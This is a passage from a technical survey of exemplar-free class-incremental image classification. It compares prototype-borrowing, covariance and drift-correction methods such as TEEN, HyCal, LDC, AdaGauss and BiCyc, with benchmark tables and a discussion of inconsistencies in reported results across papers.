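| RanPAC, borrowed statistics | 83.7 | 65.3 | 40.7 | 81.3 |

On these pre-trained features, TEEN gains less than a point over NCM, and does slightly worse than NCM on CIFAR-100. Borrowing covariances helps more, especially on cars when there are many base classes to borrow from. After the last bird task, the harmonic mean of accuracy on the current task and accuracy on all earlier classes, which is low if either is low, was 71.3 for NCM and 64.4 for FeCAM, so using covariances estimated from five images made the balance worse. With borrowed statistics, FeCAM reached 74.4.

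Part of RanPAC's gain comes from drawing artificial samples rather than from borrowing. On cars with equal tasks, sampling from the uncorrected Gaussians raised accuracy from 38.3% to 39.6%. Correcting the means added 0.2 points, and correcting the covariances added another 0.9.

### HyCal: mixing two measures of similarity

*HYCAL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces a class's reliance on its covariance when that class has few images, without borrowing from other classes. The extractor is a frozen CLIP model, and the classes come from eight unrelated domains, including aircraft, satellite pictures, organ scans and flowers. Lee and colleagues use the term "prototype drift", but they can't mean the drift that the earlier sections describe, because the features are frozen.

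HyCal adds CLIP's text features for a class name to the image features and stores a mean, a regularised covariance and the number of images $n_c$ for each class. Its score mixes Mahalanobis distance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with cosine similarity. The weight on the Mahalanobis part is

$$w_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(n_c-n_0)/s}} .$$

With $n_0=10$ and $s=5$, a class with five images gets a weight of 0.27 and one with twenty gets 0.88. The rule as printed adds the distance itself and picks the class with the highest total, which would favor distant classes, so the actual computation presumably converts the distance to a similarity first.

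The ablation gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Cosine only | Mahalanobis only | Equal mix | HyCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar total per domain | 64.7 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 70.5 |
| 5 to 50 per class | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| Equal per class, unequal totals per domain | 60.1 | 63.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 |

HyCal clearly beats Mahalanobis distance only in the second row, where the number of images varies between classes. In the third row, every class has the same number of images and therefore the same weight. Lee and colleagues also chose the best $n_0$ and $s$ for each setting, which could account for gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points. In the third setting, HyCal scored two points higher than the next best method, KLDA, a discriminant classifier on kernel features. In the second, with the domains in random order, KLDA was slightly ahead, at about 69.3% against HyCal's 68.6%.

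### Tuning prototypes with learned offsets

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Prototype Potential*, keep the extractor frozen and train the prototypes instead. Each prototype is a sum,

$$p_c=\mu_c+u_c+g_c(v_t) .$$

The class-level offset $u_c$ is a separate trainable vector for each class. The task-level offset starts from a vector $v_t$ shared by all classes of task $t$, and a small network $g_c$ turns this vector into a different shift for each class. Training uses cross-entropy and a second loss that penalises prototypes for being close to images of other classes. After the task, the method freezes the prototypes. Because gradient descent trains the offsets, this head is no longer non-parametric in the sense used here.

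To classify an image, the method reconstructs the image's features as a weighted sum of all prototypes. It then picks the class whose term alone leaves the smallest reconstruction error relative to that term's weight.

On 100 base bird species followed by ten tasks of ten species with five images per species, final accuracy was 83.3% without offsets, 84.5% with class-level offsets, 83.4% with task-level offsets and 85.1% with both. Using both had already raised accuracy on the base classes from 85.8% to 89.5% before any five-image classes were added, and this 3.7-point lead shrank to 1.8 points by the end. Much of the benefit seems to come from fitting well-sampled classes better, so the experiment is only limited evidence that offsets correct the error in prototypes computed from few examples.

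### When borrowing hurts

TEEN and its extension assume that classes with similar means also have similar other statistics. Goswami, Twardowski and van de Weijer checked this for covariances by training on 28 car models and comparing them with one new car model. Base classes with prototypes closer to the new model's also had covariances more similar to its covariance. This supports using similarity as a weight, but the check covered only one new class, and all the classes were cars. It also doesn't show that the covariances are close enough to substitute for one another.

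For the means, the trade-off has an exact form if the borrowed target $t$ is fixed. Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2026), in *Project and Mix*, derive it for blending image means with CLIP's text features:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\mu-\mu\rVert^2=(1-\alpha)^2\lVert t-\mu\rVert^2+\alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

The algebra carries over to base-class means, though only approximately, because TEEN's target depends on the noisy mean through the weights. Blending lowers the expected error only if

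$$\lVert t-\mu\rVert^2<\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, blending reduces the expected squared error if the squared distance to the target is less than three times the sampling error. With $\alpha=0.1$, the squared distance must be less than 1.22 times the sampling error. Suppose the total variance is 5 and the squared distance to the target is 2. With five images, the plain mean has an expected squared error of 1. Blending lowers this to 0.75 with $\alpha=0.5$ but raises it to 1.63 with $\alpha=0.1$. With twenty images, the plain mean's error is 0.25, and blending more than doubles it even with $\alpha=0.5$.

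Borrowing knowledge from base classes should help less as examples accumulate. *Prototype Completion for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) found this on MiniImageNet, where prototypes completed with such knowledge were more accurate than plain means with one or two images per class, but less accurate with three to five.

Borrowing is also risky when no base class is similar. The softmax weights add up to one, so cosines of 0.10 and 0.05 give the same weights, 0.69 and 0.31, as cosines of 0.90 and 0.85. A prototype for organ scans would be pulled towards aircraft and flowers as strongly as a prototype for one bird species would be pulled towards another species. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their base and new classes always come from the same dataset.

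A more accurate mean may not give a more accurate classifier. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratios for blending image means with text features across ten datasets and five networks. The ratio that minimises the error of the mean gave an accuracy 8.5 points below that of the ratio that did best on the test set. Most of the distance between text and image features was an offset common to all classes, which hardly affects which class is nearest. That particular offset doesn't arise in TEEN, because the base-class means come from the same image encoder. Choosing the ratio by leaving out one training image at a time came within 0.9 points of the best, and a similar procedure might work for choosing TEEN's $\alpha$. Even the best ratio was 1.5 and 1.9 points less accurate than two linear classifiers trained on the same few images.

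### Use with a changing extractor

None of these methods corrects feature drift, and TEEN could spread its effects to new classes. Suppose training has shifted all features by $d$ but the base prototypes have not been updated. The mean of a new class has no drift error because it comes from the current extractor, but blending it with the stale prototypes gives it an error of $(1-\alpha)d$. Covariances borrowed from the base classes would also be out of date. The base statistics therefore need drift compensation before these methods use them for new classes.

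HyCal's stored means and covariances would also become outdated as the features drift. However, multiplying all features by the same number would not affect its cosine part or Kim and Baek's length correction. Learned offsets are closest in form to a drift correction such as SDC, which also adds a vector to each old prototype. But Jiang and colleagues train their offsets on images of the class being corrected, which an exemplar-free learner no longer has when the drift occurs.

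Drift compensation doesn't remove sampling error either. If a prototype computed from five images has error $e$, even a perfect linear map $A$ leaves it with error $Ae$. Few examples also make the drift harder to estimate, since a task of five classes with five images each supplies only 25 images for fitting the map.

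## How the methods compare when tested side by side

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own method with their own training schedule, so scores from different papers can't simply be ranked. The closest thing to a common test is in Xu and Krawczyk's 2026 paper on BiCyc, which compares twelve methods on a ResNet-18 with tasks of equal size and reports averages over five runs. The network starts from random weights on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet-100, and from pre-trained weights on the bird dataset CUB-200.

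The tables below cover nine of the twelve methods. FeTrIL and FeCAM freeze the extractor after the first task. SDC, ADC, LDC and EFC keep training it and update the old class means, while AdaGauss, DPCR and BiCyc also update covariances or similar statistics. Each cell gives last accuracy followed by forgetting, both in per cent. Xu and Krawczyk give no forgetting scores for FeTrIL, FeCAM or DPCR, and no bird results for DPCR.

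| Ten tasks | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-100 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTrIL | 34.9 | 31.0 | 36.2 | 36.9 |
| FeCAM | 32.4 | 30.9 | 38.7 | 40.2 |
| SDC | 40.6 / 34.8 | 29.5 / 25.1 | 35.4 / 44.6 | 50.3 / 10.9 |
| ADC | 46.5 / 21.9 | 32.3 / 30.2 | 38.3 / 32.4 | 49.5 / 12.8 |
| LDC | 45.4 / 21.7 | 34.2 / 24.7 | 51.4 / 25.7 | 47.5 / 13.6 |
| EFC | 43.5 / 23.1 | 34.5 / 23.5 | 50.9 / 21.5 | 51.0 / 10.7 |
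| AdaGauss | 46.8 / 16.7 | 32.9 / 18.7 | 51.1 / 20.6 | 52.9 / 11.6 |
| DPCR | 50.2 | 34.3 | 49.9 | – |
| BiCyc | 50.6 / 13.5 | 35.4 / 12.0 | 52.7 / 18.2 | 53.7 / 11.3 |

| Twenty tasks | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-100 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTrIL | 23.3 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 34.6 |
| FeCAM | 21.1 | 24.9 | 29.0 | 36.2 |
| SDC | 32.3 / 35.9 | 26.3 / 29.4 | 19.4 / 54.4 | 27.9 / 17.3 |
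| ADC | 35.1 / 31.0 | 18.1 / 36.8 | 25.1 / 33.4 | 35.4 / 21.3 |
| LDC | 35.5 / 25.6 | 24.9 / 30.7 | 28.5 / 32.9 | 27.2 / 23.9 |
| EFC | 32.4 / 24.7 | 28.4 / 30.1 | 38.6 / 23.8 | 46.1 / 14.8 |
| AdaGauss | 37.9 / 21.0 | 27.5 / 23.1 | 42.6 / 22.9 | 45.0 / 16.9 |
| DPCR | 39.8 | 25.6 | 37.3 | – |
| BiCyc | 41.5 / 16.6 | 30.2 / 18.9 | 43.8 / 20.8 | 43.7 / 17.5 |

BiCyc has the highest accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but some of its leads are too small to show that it is better. On ten-task CIFAR-100 it is 0.4 points ahead of DPCR, while the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 to 0.9. On twenty-task ImageNet-100 it leads AdaGauss by 1.2 points, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.6.

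### When freezing beats correction

Freezing the extractor sometimes works as well as correcting old prototypes, or better. On ImageNet-100 split into twenty tasks, FeCAM, which freezes the extractor, reaches 29.0%, well ahead of SDC and ADC and about level with LDC. AdaGauss and BiCyc score about 14 points higher than FeCAM. On a bird dataset split into twenty tasks, FeCAM beats SDC, ADC and LDC, and EFC scores highest.

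SDC and EFC correct prototypes with similar weighted averages, but on twenty-task ImageNet-100, EFC's accuracy is almost exactly twice SDC's. Most of the difference is probably because EFC also limits changes to the features and rehearses its prototypes.

Xu and Krawczyk average forgetting over all tasks, so adding this average to last accuracy gives the mean of each task's best accuracy at any stage. On twenty-task ImageNet-100, SDC had the highest mean peak, at 73.8%, compared with 65.5% for AdaGauss and 64.6% for BiCyc, but it had lost nearly three quarters of that accuracy by the end of training.

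On ten-task TinyImageNet, BiCyc's peak accuracy is 47.4%, compared with 51.6% for AdaGauss, 58.0% for EFC and 62.5% for ADC. BiCyc's forgetting is low there partly because its accuracy falls from a lower peak. A high peak doesn't always mean better learning, though, because a head that predicts the newest classes too often also scores well on them.

BiCyc's advantage is largest on old tasks. On ten-task CIFAR-100, its lead over EFC on those tasks often exceeds 15 to 20 points from the middle of the sequence onward. Its final lead across all tasks is 7.1 points, so its lead on recent tasks must be much smaller.

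As on CIFAR-100, a large first task can reverse the ranking on ImageNet-100. With ten equal tasks, AdaGauss beat FeCAM by 12.4 points. When Rypeść and colleagues put half the classes in the first task and split the rest into ten more, FeCAM reached 67.6% and AdaGauss 62.8%.

### Distances to the true class means

Accuracy depends on the features and the head as well as on the correction, so measuring how far corrected prototypes are from oracle prototypes tests the correction more directly.

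Gomez-Villa and colleagues applied SDC and LDC to the same kind of network on CIFAR-100 and measured the cosine distance between each corrected prototype and its oracle. The SDC distances centred on about 0.1 (an angle of 26 degrees) after the second task and spread further as tasks accumulated. The LDC distances stayed centred between 0 and 0.05 (at most 18 degrees), even after the last task.

The accuracies are consistent with these distances. On ten-task CIFAR-100, SDC raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while LDC raised it by about 5. On ImageNet-100, SDC scored 42.6%, compared with 44.0% without correction, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

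In Xu and Krawczyk's measurements after ten CIFAR-100 tasks, BiCyc's prototypes were closer to their oracles on average than those of AdaGauss or LDC, and fewer had large errors. But these were Euclidean distances in differently trained networks, so they are not strictly comparable. The comparison with AdaGauss is fairer, because BiCyc uses AdaGauss's 64-feature layer and much of its training procedure. Even so, BiCyc's advantage over AdaGauss may not come entirely from a better map, because the features of the first task's classes also seem to have moved less under BiCyc, which would leave less drift to correct.

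Rypeść and colleagues trained the network the same way for every correction they compared, so AdaGauss's 29% smaller error in the means on ImageNet-100 came from the correction itself. They repeated the test on bird images with a pre-trained network, and AdaGauss again improved the stored distributions after every task.

He and colleagues also compared the three corrections on TinyImageNet, again using identical extractors. With ten tasks, accuracy was 30.7% for ADC, 32.9% for LDC and 33.5% for DPCR's projections. With twenty tasks, it fell to 18.6%, 23.6% and 24.9%. ADC's low accuracy on the twenty-task sequence in Xu and Krawczyk's table, 18.1%, therefore seems to come from the correction itself rather than from training.

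### The same methods in different papers

Scores for the same method on the same benchmark can differ by ten points or more between papers. The next table gives last accuracy, in per cent, on ten-task ImageNet-100 from three papers that all use a ResNet-18.

| Method | Xu and Krawczyk | He and colleagues | Gomez-Villa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 26.4 | 36.5 | 38.7 |
| FeCAM | 38.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
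| SDC | 35.4 | 37.7 | 42.6 |
| ADC | 38.3 | 46.7 | – |
| LDC | 41.7 (rerun) | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| DPCR | 49.9 | 52.2 | – |

Xu and Krawczyk report the lowest figure in every row. Their main table shows the published 51.4% for LDC, and they mention only in the text that the public code gave them 41.7%. That is lower than the 44.0% that Gomez-Villa and colleagues obtained with no correction, so the difference probably arose when the extractor was trained. He and colleagues obtained 50.0%, which supports the published score.

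This matters for the result on twenty tasks, where Xu and Krawczyk list LDC at 28.5%, just below FeCAM. He and colleagues instead found LDC ahead of FeCAM, measuring 34.9% for LDC, 32.2% for ADC, 28.6% for FeCAM and 23.6% for SDC. They also tested ACIL and DS-AL, which freeze the extractor after the first task and fit a ridge-regression head. These reached 33.1% and 34.1%, close to LDC. Whether LDC beats freezing the extractor on this sequence therefore depends a good deal on which head is used with the frozen extractor.

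Some results in the common test appear to be copied from earlier papers rather than rerun. Xu and Krawczyk write that they ran earlier methods with public code, but their ImageNet-100 results for FeTrIL, FeCAM and AdaGauss match the AdaGauss paper to the decimal, including the standard deviations, as do their bird results for FeTrIL, FeCAM and EFC. Separate sets of five training runs would almost never agree that closely. Xu and Krawczyk also say they took DPCR's ImageNet-100 scores from He and colleagues, but they list 49.9% with ten tasks, while He and colleagues report 52.2%.

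EFC's lead on twenty bird tasks depends on combining results from different papers. Its 46.1% comes from the AdaGauss paper by Rypeść and colleagues, where AdaGauss scores higher, at 47.4%. Xu and Krawczyk list AdaGauss at 45.0%. They report using 64 features in all experiments, whereas Rypeść and colleagues used 32 for birds, which may explain some of the difference between the two AdaGauss scores.

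On TinyImageNet, the ranking of BiCyc and AdaGauss depends on a correction to the task splits. Rypeść and colleagues reported 36.5% for AdaGauss with ten tasks and 31.3% with twenty, both higher than BiCyc's scores. According to Xu and Krawczyk, the public AdaGauss code built its tasks from only the first 100 of the 200 classes. Under the standard split, they found 32.9% and 27.5%, which puts AdaGauss below both BiCyc and EFC.

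Scores for older baselines vary even more between papers. Learning without Forgetting scored 17.6% on twenty-task CIFAR-100 in Xu and Krawczyk's table and 36.3% in He and colleagues' table. A score of 36.3% would put it ahead of LDC and EFC in Xu and Krawczyk's table. He and colleagues also varied brightness and contrast in their CIFAR-100 training images, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

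Each of these groups tested its own method against others, and that method came out best on most of the group's benchmarks. Xu and Krawczyk did make some choices that didn't favor their own method, BiCyc. They used LDC's published score instead of their much lower rerun, reported higher ImageNet-100 results for EFC than earlier papers had, and kept BiCyc's default settings after finding better ones. Still, the top three methods are nearly level on ten-task ImageNet-100, where BiCyc's 52.7% is only 0.5 points above DPCR's score from He and colleagues and 1.3 points above LDC's published score.

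### Storage and training time

He et al. also compared DPCR with methods that store old images, using a single class order. On ten-task CIFAR-100, DPCR reached 49.6%, compared with 39.6% for iCaRL with class means and 500 stored images, and 46.8% with 1,000. On twenty-task ImageNet-100, the replay method FOSTER reached 47.9% with 1,000 stored images, ahead of DPCR's 40.8%.

Going without exemplars doesn't necessarily save memory. A thousand uncompressed CIFAR-100 images take about 3 MB, whereas DPCR's statistics for 100 classes take about 105 MB in 32-bit numbers. AdaGauss and BiCyc, with only 64 features, need less than 1 MB.

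Freezing the feature extractor saves training time. Rypeść and colleagues timed training on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, on one consumer graphics card. FeCAM, which freezes its extractor, took 6 minutes, while AdaGauss took 86 and EFC took 94. In their accuracy tests, AdaGauss scored 13.7 points higher than FeCAM.

### Pre-trained vision transformers

Rao and colleagues tested the Hopfield-based correction HopDC on a vision transformer pre-trained with labels. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after the last of the ten tasks in each dataset. TSVD adapts the network to the first task and then freezes it, while SLCA++ keeps fine-tuning it at a low learning rate.

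| Method | Birds | Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSVD | 89.2 | 75.1 | 88.2 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| SLCA++ | 86.6 | 74.0 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 82.5 |
| LoRA with distillation, no correction | 87.1 | 80.5 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Finetuning with distillation, HopDC | 87.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 80.1 | 85.2 |
| All classes together | 88.4 | 86.8 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 88.1 |

HopDC leads SLCA++ by 2.7 points on average, mostly because it is 8.5 points ahead on the cars dataset. It is slightly behind SLCA++ on CIFAR-100. On the birds dataset, TSVD beats even the network trained on all classes together. Without any correction, LoRA with distillation comes within half a point of the best average.

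Rao and colleagues took the scores of existing methods from other papers, which introduces the same uncertainty as before. They list RanPAC at 87.0% on CIFAR-100 and 72.2% on cars, while McDonnell and colleagues, who developed RanPAC, reported 92.2% and 77.5%. Differences in pre-trained weights or class order may explain these gaps of about five points, but the gaps are larger than HopDC's average lead over SLCA++.

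The type of pre-training also affects how much a correction helps. HopDC hardly improved LoRA with distillation on the transformer above, but added an average of 6.5 points on a transformer pre-trained without labels. On the latter, it also raised plain finetuning from 62.6% to 78.5%.

Rao and colleagues then built a longer and more varied sequence, with 1,001 classes from seven datasets in 14 tasks and at most 128 training images per class. They tried three pre-trained transformers with five ways of training each. HopDC raised accuracy in all 15 combinations, while an earlier correction based on a linear map lowered it in seven, usually by less than a point. In one combination, LoRA with distillation on the transformer pre-trained with labels, HopDC added 0.7 points, while replacing a shared-covariance head with one that blends shared and class covariances added 3.7.

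Many small tasks remain difficult even with a stronger pre-trained network. When Rypeść and colleagues replaced AdaGauss's ResNet-18 with a small vision transformer on bird images, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 68.2% with ten tasks, but only from 47.4% to 48.9% with twenty.

### What the benchmarks leave out

In nearly all of these tests, classes arrive in tasks with clear boundaries, each class has a similar number of images, and no old class returns. If the data changed gradually, it would be unclear when to save a copy of the extractor and when to update the prototypes. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that HopDC doesn't work without defined boundaries. But the benchmarks may be too hard in one respect, since a returning class would supply new images for recomputing its mean.

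Settings are also easier to choose in these tests than in practice. For example, He and colleagues used a ridge penalty of 200 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet-100. Anyone learning from a new stream of classes would have to choose the penalty before seeing the rest of the stream.

Most of the evidence from networks trained from scratch covers 100 or 200 classes and at most twenty tasks. Xu and Krawczyk did not test BiCyc on the full 1,000-class ImageNet because the test would have taken several weeks of continuous computing. A test on the full ImageNet by He and colleagues used one class order, ten tasks and the same settings as their ImageNet-100 experiments. DPCR reached 35.5%, LDC 35.2%, the frozen method DS-AL 33.7% and ADC 31.3%.

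DPCR led DS-AL by only 1.8 points on full ImageNet, compared with 6.6 on ten-task ImageNet-100 and 13.4 on ten-task CIFAR-100. The first ImageNet task contains 100 classes instead of ten, which gives a frozen extractor much better features. Small benchmarks with small first tasks may therefore exaggerate how much a method gains by continuing to train the extractor.
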